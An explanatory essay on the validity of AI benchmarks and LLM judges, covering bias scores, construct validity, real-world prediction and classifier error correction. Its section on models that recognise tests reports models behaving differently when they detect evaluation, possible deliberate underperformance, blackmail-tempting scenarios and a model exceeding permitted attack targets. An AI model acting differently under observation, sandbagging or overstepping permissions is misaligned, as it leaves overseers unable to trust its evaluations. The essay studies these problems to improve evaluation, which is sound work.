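The direction of a model's errors is more informative about bias than their number. A model that misreads the passage at random will choose Maria about as often as John, while one that relies on the stereotype will choose John more often. BBQ has a separate bias score that accounts for the direction of errors, but developers usually report accuracy. In the announcements of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was the only measure of bias.

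Knowledge can also make a model look biased. In DecodingTrust-Fair, another benchmark in the study, models predict whether a person of a given age, sex, race and education earns more than $50,000, and they are penalised when their predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of income inequality may give more unequal answers. This benchmark was 0.14 closer to knowledge than to bias on the relabelling statistic.

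### Benchmarks that resemble each other because of their design

Desai and colleagues found that bias scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. If gender bias is a single trait, the pattern should be reversed, and BBQ's questions about gender should agree better with another benchmark's questions about gender than with BBQ's own questions about race.

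They also took each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and predicted the correlation between their scores from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text with an LLM judge. A shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138, so format was about twice as strong a predictor.

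These data don't separate format from concept well. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used an LLM judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so judge scoring and refusal overlap almost entirely in this sample. The one multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the judged refusal benchmarks, as we would expect if format mattered, but this is only one case. Scoring each concept in every format, as in the table of chatbots, would fix this problem.

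### General ability and model size

Two abilities can be distinct and still rank models in the same order. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Similarly, larger and more expensively trained models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests of ability will produce similar rankings when the sample includes both very small and very large models. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this effect.

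The same problem affects safety scores. In 2024, Ren and colleagues combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one general capability score for 26 chat models. It correlated at 0.82 with ETHICS, a test of knowledge about everyday morality, and at 0.81 with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Those correlations are about as high as the one between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". By contrast, more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (−0.67). Ren and colleagues also cautioned that a low correlation with capability, which even random scores would have, doesn't make a benchmark good.

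Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate ability from size. Psychologists' factor models explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus an error peculiar to each test, but they ignore model size. Computer scientists' scaling laws predict performance from size. One version first condenses the scores into a few dimensions, but it makes no allowance for errors peculiar to one test. Kearns combines the two approaches:

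ability = w · log(size) + remainder

score = weighted sum of abilities + error

The remainder is how much better or worse a model is than expected for its size. The error includes effects specific to a single test, such as an awkward answer format. Kearns also rescales the scores, because performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow.

Kearns used the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of models on the hidden task to estimate how those abilities relate to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the combined model, 1.473 for the version of scaling laws without test-specific errors, and 3.561 for predictions from size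 alone.

The combined model did better than size alone on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that its estimated abilities contain information beyond size. Its lead over the closer rival is much less convincing. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average advantage comes from a single task about sequences of events.

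Earlier researchers had found one dominant factor behind models' scores and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns argues that this factor is a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor model of these data, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In a model that combined an S-shaped curve with information about size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But a model with the curve and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve broke up the dominant factor. A simpler and more informative calculation is the average correlation between tasks, which fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed what size could predict, so size accounts for some of the agreement between tasks but leaves most of it unexplained.

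The method also needs to know each model's size, which companies with closed models rarely publish.

### Finding out why scores agree or disagree

Some useful measures have parts that need not agree. Doctors calculate a newborn's Apgar score by adding up points for five signs, including heart rate, breathing and skin colour. Desai and colleagues cite it as a case where weak correlations between the parts are no sign of poor measurement, and they think many safety concepts may have several dimensions too. For example, a developer can stop a chatbot from leaking email addresses without changing how it responds to requests for poison. If safety does have several dimensions, every benchmark in a group of weakly correlated safety benchmarks could be good, but it would be a mistake to treat one of them as a measure of safety overall.

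When two measures of a trait don't agree, Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Random error is a fourth, and an evaluator can easily check for it by repeating both tests with fresh questions. Desai's study used only 30 questions from MATH, so the score of a model that gets half of them right is uncertain by about 18 points either way.

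An evaluator can check whether a concept has separate parts by measuring each suspected part with two different methods. Suppose a multiple-choice test and a judged test of privacy rank models similarly, and so do two such tests of insulting language, but the privacy rankings are unrelated to the insult rankings. Then privacy and insulting language are separate and need separate scores. If the two privacy tests disagree with each other, either at least one is faulty or "privacy" is still too broad, and someone has to read the questions to find out which.

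*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends applying item factor analysis to the answers to individual questions. This method looks for groups of questions that the same models tend to get right. If a benchmark's questions fall into several groups, its total score may combine several abilities. The paper also warns against fitting a curve that assumes a single ability without first checking that assumption. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks probably violate it. Evaluators usually publish only total scores, so the paper introduces a public collection of more than 10.7 million individual answers from 444 models.

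When scores agree strongly, the evaluator can calculate how much of the agreement general ability would produce on its own. Suppose two honesty benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with general ability. That alone would make them correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the observed correlation is 0.64, nothing suggests that they share anything else. If it is 0.80, a correlation of 0.44 remains after adjusting for general ability. Honesty could explain it, but so could a shared scoring format. Desai and colleagues suggest an adjustment of this kind for future work. The adjustment suits honesty benchmarks better than reasoning benchmarks, because reasoning is presumably a large part of general ability and would be removed too.

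It also helps to write down the expected pattern of correlations in advance, as Cronbach and Meehl's approach requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes that reasoning scores should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. The second prediction may well fail simply because larger models are better at both reasoning and social intelligence.

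An experiment can test whether two benchmarks measure different things by changing one ability within the same model. Giving a model an encyclopedia during the test should raise its score on a knowledge benchmark but not on self-contained logic puzzles. If both scores rise, the puzzles depend on facts that their makers did not intend to test. If only the knowledge score rises, the two benchmarks measure at least partly different things, even if they rank all 53 models in the same order.

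## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as how many faulty clauses a model misses in a law firm's own contracts. Comparing benchmarks with one another cannot show how a model will behave in use.

### Ranking, score and explanation

Suppose model A scores 80% on a benchmark of contract questions and model B scores 70%. The firm might infer any of three things:

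- The ranking carries over: A will make fewer mistakes than B on the firm's contracts.
- The score carries over: A will handle about 80% of the firm's contracts correctly.
- The explanation carries over: if A's errors on the benchmark came from long documents, long documents will also cause its errors at the firm, which can then have a lawyer check those.

Each claim usually needs more evidence than the one before. If both models do 30 points worse at the firm, the benchmark still ranks them correctly but overstates their scores. A score can also match by coincidence, for instance if the firm's contracts are easier than the benchmark's because they are shorter, but harder because they are badly scanned. The explanation is then wrong even though the score is right.

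A pragmatist would say that stable rankings are enough, because a firm that has already decided to buy a model only needs to know which one is best and can't wait for a theory of legal reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), who criticise average scores in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, accept that average accuracy is of some use for choosing between systems, though not for predicting success on a particular question.

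The argument fails for anyone who has to decide whether to use a particular model. A hospital considering a chatbot for its patients needs to know how often the chatbot's advice will be wrong. Knowing that it beats two other chatbots helps little, since all three may be worse than no chatbot.

Models' rankings on a test don't always match their rankings in use either. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), gave models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had written for people. They also gave them related practical tasks, such as writing a reference letter for "Kelly, a 20 year old student". The questionnaires correlated with one another much as theory predicts (0.47 between sexism and racism). But *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that the questionnaires ranked the models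 differently from the practical tasks, and that the models whose answers were less sexist or racist tended to behave worse in the corresponding tasks.

### Why sound studies may not add up

Claims about use usually rest on several studies, each by different people. Reynolds argues that good evidence for every step is not automatically good evidence for the conclusion. The argument runs as follows:

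1. Getting from a benchmark score to a claim about use takes several inferences: from the test questions to similar questions, from the model to a product built on it, from the product's drafts to drafts that a person has reviewed, and from those to the consequences.
2. Two inferences form a chain only if the first ends where the second begins. Both must concern the same system, the same kinds of cases, the same operating conditions, the same outcome and the same period. Any difference needs evidence of its own.
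3. Even when all five match, the second inference must hold regardless of how the first turned out, and the uncertainty in both must carry through to the conclusion.

One of Reynolds's hypothetical examples breaks the second condition. A model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the benchmark supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. The product's search overlooks a decisive case on 20% of requests, so one memo in five is defective. Both studies are correct, but neither measured this failure, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers were looking for invented citations, not missing ones. A manager relying on the two studies might multiply the model's 10% error rate by the 1% that lawyers miss and expect only one bad memo in a thousand.

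Some vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. A study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, found that tools from two leading vendors hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The third condition is easier to overlook. Suppose two studies cover the same systems and the same requests. The first finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer flawed drafts, and the second finds that reviewers catch 90% of flawed drafts. The reviewers catch every invented citation but no omitted cases:

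| Per 100 drafts | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an invented citation | 4 | 50 |
| Drafts that omit a decisive case | 6 | 0 |
| Flawed drafts left after review, predicted from the 90% catch rate | 1 | 5 |
| Flawed drafts actually left after review | 6 | 0 |

The reviewers did catch 54 of the 60 flawed drafts, or 90%. Yet the combined prediction gets even the ranking wrong. In symbols, with B for the benchmark score, D for the state of the draft and Z for the state of the final memo:

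P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B), summed over the possible states of the draft

The review study gives P(Z | D), the chance that a flaw survives review, averaged over all the systems, but the calculation requires P(Z | D, B), the same chance for systems with a particular score. The first can replace the second only if a flaw's chance of surviving review doesn't depend on the system's score.

One objection is that under Kane's approach to validity, evaluators must already support each assumption between a score and a decision. Reynolds agrees, and offers the argument as a way to find unstated assumptions. A more practical objection is that a determined critic can always name another difference between the test and the workplace. The firm can avoid much of that dispute by testing the finished memos directly. For example, it could run 200 of its own past requests through the product and the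 firm's lawyers, then count the defects in the memos.

That study would support a decision about this product, but it would not validate the benchmark. The product has one benchmark score, which is the same for all 200 requests, so it cannot explain why some of them went wrong. To find out whether the benchmark predicts results at the firm, someone would have to test several systems on the same requests. The sample size would then be the number of systems, however many requests each one handles.

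### Code that passes its tests and fails review

SWE-bench Verified gives a model credit when its change to a program passes hidden tests. In an open-source project, a proposed change, called a pull request (PR), also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the programmers who decide what goes into the code. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

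METR paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes written by AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had previously accepted all of them. METR treated 68% as the best achievable result and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

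Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 points below benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects. Some were only badly written, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. A score of 60% therefore greatly overstates the share of real issues resolved if it is read as "resolves 60% of real issues".

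The evidence about rankings is weaker, because five models are too few to estimate how well one ranking predicts another. In the one informative upgrade, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests noticeably more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, mainly because the additional passing changes were poorly written. METR does not object to using benchmarks to compare models.

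The gap may be smaller than 24 points. Human contributors can revise their work after a maintainer's comments, whereas the models had one attempt, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. METR also assumed that a maintainer would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found one exception, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Exceptions are likely, because OpenAI's audits found overly strict tests. OpenAI notes that these tasks came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the description, the accepted code and the tests do not always match.

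### Medical knowledge in the hands of patients

The company with the health chatbot tested its model on complete questions, each in a single message. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what happens when ordinary people do the asking. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that a good answer might mention. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

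Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the fourth group at choosing a response, and worse at naming a condition.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. Overall, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when given the full text. Only 34% of their suggestions were correct, and people often chose badly among them. A benchmark that gives the model a complete description and grades its reply doesn't measure what people leave out or how well they choose among the suggestions.

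Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted the results. They scored the models on 236 questions on matching topics from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded, and the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. Noise may explain part of this mismatch, since some topics had very few questions (tinnitus had six). The comparison also tests only whether MedQA predicts which topics go badly. With three models, the study cannot establish whether MedQA ranks models correctly.

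Next, they replaced the people with GPT-4o playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did. Scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients to diagnose were no harder than the others for people. When the task was to choose a response, a 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a difference of only 2 or 3 points among people.

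The researchers collected these data in 2024 from people who were not actually ill, using models much weaker than today's, so the size of the gap may have changed. The gap also depends on the user. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed rheumatic diseases. Those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than patients which symptoms matter and which suggestions to believe, so results from one group are little help in deciding whether to offer a chatbot to the other.

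### Predicting success from what a task demands

An average score assigns every question the same chance of success, so it cannot identify which ones a model will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues try to predict these failures from what each question requires. They wrote 18 rating scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and volume of work. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5 or more". GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with the consensus of five people.

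The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. For each model, they trained a small program to predict success from the ratings and from how hard it is to guess the answer. They used AUC, as Desai and colleagues did, to measure how well the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones. An average score has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. For comparison, they also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the question:

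| Questions to predict | AUC from demand ratings | AUC from question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings lose less accuracy on unfamiliar material, as we would expect if they describe something real about why models fail. They can also explain scores that seem to conflict. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, although both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question needs quantitative reasoning at level 2, and the model succeeds about half the time at level 4.5. The hard olympiad problems have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5.

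This is the best evidence here that an explanation of performance on some questions can apply to others, but all of those questions came from benchmarks. The ratings describe only the task, so they might have predicted that GPT-4o would diagnose the Oxford scenarios from the full text, but not that people would often leave important details out of their first message.

The predictions were also less accurate for the strongest model in the study. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same work, report that the AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. They attribute this partly to having too few questions hard enough to make o1 fail. Current models are far stronger than o1, so evaluators would have to add harder questions and extend the scales before relying on this method.

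### Models that recognise a test

All of these studies assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. But a language model may notice signs of a test, such as an oddly tidy problem or an implausible emergency, and act differently.

The simplest way to measure whether models recognise tests is to ask them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They showed them to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output would go to a user or to a grader. A transcript's score is the share of replies that indicate a test. The AUC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the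 study recognised tests better than its older ones.

Asking a model "was this a test?" may itself make it more likely to answer yes. Li and colleagues use AUC because it stays the same if the question has this effect equally on both kinds of transcript. AUC can still be distorted if the effect is stronger for some transcripts than for others. The wording of the question can also make a large difference. On transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never pointed to a test when asked about the motive for the conversation, but did so about 90% of the time or more when asked about the conversation's origin.

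The choice of real transcripts also affects the results. All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and which model wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. A researcher who took all the real transcripts from Claude would therefore tend to overestimate how well models recognise tests.

A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not think about it unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looks at both recognition and unprompted thought in four models, using simulated work at an AI company. Researchers can count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, but this misses cases where the model notices and doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), six models gave no sign of suspicion in more than 93.9% of their responses, although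 the researchers could tell tests from real use by looking at the models' internal activity.

Developers have run into the problem in their own safety tests. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, the rate at which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognising the tests, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

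Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, murder or framing someone. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations because the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did.

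Researchers can test whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. They find the internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, weaken it while the model works, and compare the model's conduct with and without the change. Li and colleagues cite several such experiments, including ones in Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and report that the intervention changed safety-related behaviour. So recognition is at least partly a cause of the behaviour recorded in tests. However, interfering with a model's internal activity can disturb other things too, so the size of the change may not reflect the effect of recognition alone. A fair experiment would also weaken some unrelated activity by the same amount and check whether conduct changes just as much.

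### Why conduct is harder to test than ability

Recognising a test cannot give a model a skill it lacks. If a model proves a new theorem, it can prove theorems, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Recognition can still distort tests of ability, because the model may deliberately underperform, or may realise that the task comes from a benchmark and search for the answers. Evaluators can guard against such searches by checking what the model looked up.

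In a test of conduct, the model is usually capable of both good and bad behaviour, and whether it recognises the test may determine which one the evaluator sees. Suppose two models never exceed their permissions in situations they recognise as tests. The first exceeds them in 10% of other situations and recognises 90% of tests, so evaluators will observe a rate of 1%. The second exceeds them in 5% of other situations but recognises only 40% of tests, so evaluators will observe a rate of 3%. The first model therefore exceeds its permissions a third as often as the second in testing, but twice as often in use.

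Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test than in use because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real. An evaluator therefore can't assume that true rates of bad behaviour are higher than measured ones.

This caution applies even when a model never fails a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and says the result should be considered alongside the findings on test awareness.

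An evaluator can at least publish a recognition rate next to each conduct score. In the invented example, a reader who knew that the first model recognised 90% of tests could work out that its 1% in tests might mean 10% in use. Evaluators can also replay real conversations, deleting the last few messages and having the new model write its own. This makes the test more realistic, but the older messages still come from a different model. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, how realistic a conversation seemed still depended on which model had originally written it.

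## How often a classifier is wrong, and how to correct for it

Even if a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, someone has to count its bad outputs. If a classifier counts them, its errors can double the measured harm rate or reverse the ranking of two models. An evaluator who knows the classifier's error rates can partly correct for these errors. But those rates come from comparing the classifier's labels with reference labels, so the evaluator has to check the reference labels first.

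### A useless judge with 95% agreement

Suppose experts label 5% of a chatbot's outputs harmful, and a judge labels every output "safe". The judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches none of the harmful outputs. A second judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs and correctly labels 95% of the safe ones. It is far more useful, yet it agrees with the experts slightly less often, 94.75% of the time.

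Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. The best-known statistic of this kind is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its own proportion of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. For the judge that always answers "safe", chance agreement is 95%, the same as the observed agreement, so κ is 0. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is also 0 (0 + 1 − 1). The second judge has a J of 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85.

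Kappa still depends on how common harm is. The second judge has a κ of 0.61 on these outputs, but would have a κ of 0.85 if half the outputs were harmful and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Its J is 0.85 in both cases. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy* choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order.

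In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 outputs broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B was right more often overall (90% against 85%), but A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). J matters for comparing models because it is the fraction of a true difference that appears in the judge's results. If two models' true violation rates differ by 10 points, the measured gap will be about 6 points with A and about 5 with B. A's advantage is smaller than this suggests, though, because its extra false alarms add random noise. At violation rates near 8%, telling two models apart would take almost the same number of outputs with either judge.

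Kappa also assumes that the same two raters labelled everything. Other coefficients, such as Krippendorff's alpha, are needed when the panel's members change or when ratings use a five-point scale. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may differ.

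A single agreement coefficient can hide a label that the judge rarely gets right. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an LLM judge and one human rater sorted 105 responses by type and agreed on 72. The judge matched 35 of the 38 responses that the rater had labelled as compliance, but only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". This judge is therefore too unreliable to count how often models offer safe help, though with only one rater we can't tell whether the judge or the rater misunderstood the category.

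### Errors and disagreements among experts

Medical researchers call their reference test a "gold standard", but *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* notes that many such tests are only the best available. The same is true of experts who label AI outputs, and their mistakes can make an accurate judge look inaccurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. The expert labels 45 of them harmful, along with 19 safe ones, for 64 "harmful" labels in all. A flawless judge flags exactly the 50 harmful outputs. Measured against the expert's labels, it seems to have missed 19 of 64, a sensitivity of 70%.

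*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives formulas that remove this distortion when someone knows the expert's error rates. The formulas work only if the judge and the expert make mistakes independently. If both tend to overlook the same well-disguised harm, their shared misses count as correct answers, and the judge appears more accurate than it is.

Some disagreements involve no error. Many comments could reasonably be labeled either toxic or harmless, and a rater who must pick one label will choose by habit. If an expert chooses "harmless" whenever in doubt and a judge chooses "toxic", their labels will differ on every borderline comment, even if both would have accepted either label.

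Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that forcing raters to pick one label can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. They compared forced choices with "response sets", in which a rater marks every label that seems reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, the judge chosen using forced-choice labels performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

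The size of the effect depends on what the raters would have marked, which existing datasets often don't record. An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* used toxicity labels in which each rater had given one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who did not choose "toxic" would have accepted that label too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most suitable filter when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was when it was 30% or more.

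An evaluator can avoid this guesswork by adding a "could be either" option. If experts mark 3% of outputs as clearly harmful and another 4% as arguable, the harm rate is between 3% and 7%. Correcting for the judge's errors can't narrow that range, because the range comes from the definition of harm.

Sometimes experts disagree because they labelled carelessly, not because an output has several defensible answers. Evaluators can check by giving the same experts some of the same outputs again a few weeks later. Disagreements caused by slips of attention should mostly disappear, while those caused by real differences of interpretation should recur.

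### Outputs that experts cannot check

All this assumes that an attentive expert can tell a good output from a bad one. This assumption is becoming less safe as models write proofs and programs that few people can follow.

The best substitute is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An evaluator can run a program, have software verify a formal proof, or carry out the experiment a model proposed. Where no such check exists, the evaluator can insert a mistake into a solution known to be correct and see whether the judge finds it. This measures the judge's sensitivity to planted mistakes, which may be easier to spot than the ones a very capable model makes by itself.

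A majority vote among LLM judges is a much weaker reference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which another type of judge had been confident and wrong. The median verdict of three LLM judges repeated the wrong answer in 73 of them. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since a wrong label would make every good judge look wrong. Either way, unanimity among the judges couldn't have settled whether they or the labels were right.

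### Labelling only what a classifier has flagged

Experts are expensive and harmful outputs are rare, so evaluators are tempted to show experts only the outputs that a classifier has flagged. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a similar problem with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in the others.

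The resulting distortion, called verification bias, makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. Researchers often overlook it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

If 500 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 450 of the harmful outputs and 475 of the safe ones. If experts read only those 925, they see none of the harmful outputs the judge missed and none of the safe outputs it cleared, so the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

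The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged outputs as well, and to weight each one by the number of outputs it represents. This works poorly when the classifier misses few cases. Here, the 9,075 unflagged outputs contain 50 harmful ones. If experts read 200 of them, each represents about 45 outputs. The experts have a one in three chance of finding no harmful output and estimating the sensitivity at 100%. If they find three, they will estimate it at 77%.

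Verification bias also limits *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), an audit that compared several safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average the judges did little better than chance. People had labelled only outputs that a different classifier had flagged as harmful, and 22% of these were actually harmful. The sample therefore left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest outputs to judge, and any harmful outputs that classifier had missed. The audit is good evidence that safety judges can fail on difficult outputs, but it can't be used to estimate their error rates for everything a model writes.

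### How a true rate of 5% becomes 9.25%

Suppose the experts have labelled both harmful and harmless outputs and found that the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. Of the 10,000 outputs, 500 are harmful, a true rate of 5%. The judge flags 925, which gives a measured rate of 9.25%, and 475 of those flags (51%) are false.

Both figures depend heavily on prevalence, the true share of harmful outputs:

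| True harm rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of its alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 51% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

The judge's reported rate equals the true rate only when a third of the outputs are harmful. Below that point, the reported rate is too high because false alarms outnumber misses, and above it the reported rate is too low. If a developer cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by only about a third.

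Since the errors follow a simple formula, the evaluator can run it backwards. Let θ be the true harm rate, p the rate the judge reports, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the harmful outputs and a share 1 − Sp of the safe ones:

p = θ · Se + (1 − θ) · (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = θ · (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp). The expression in the first bracket is J. Solving for θ:

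θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J

In the example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that the formula remains correct when harm becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

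They may not stay the same. Imagine that the developer updates the chatbot, which now discusses medicines in blunter language. The true harm rate is still 5%, but the judge's specificity has slipped from 0.95 to 0.93 without anyone noticing. The judge flags 4.5% of all outputs correctly and 6.65% wrongly, and reports 11.15%. The evaluator applies the old correction:

(0.1115 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.072

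The "corrected" rate is 7.2%, so the new version seems to produce harmful outputs almost 50% more often than the old one. The mistake doesn't show in the arithmetic, and a routine check might miss it too, because experts would need to label about 1,800 safe outputs to measure specificity to within one percentage point. An equal drop in sensitivity, from 0.90 to 0.88, would affect the corrected rate much less, bringing it to 4.9%, because only one output in 20 is harmful.

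When a judge is weak, the correction can also produce a range too wide to be very informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes judges that monitor deployed agents handling customers' transactions. With a sensitivity of about 0.2, a reported defect rate of 10% implies a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the specificity, which the paper had to assume. No correction can help when a judge flags nothing, as happened in one case.

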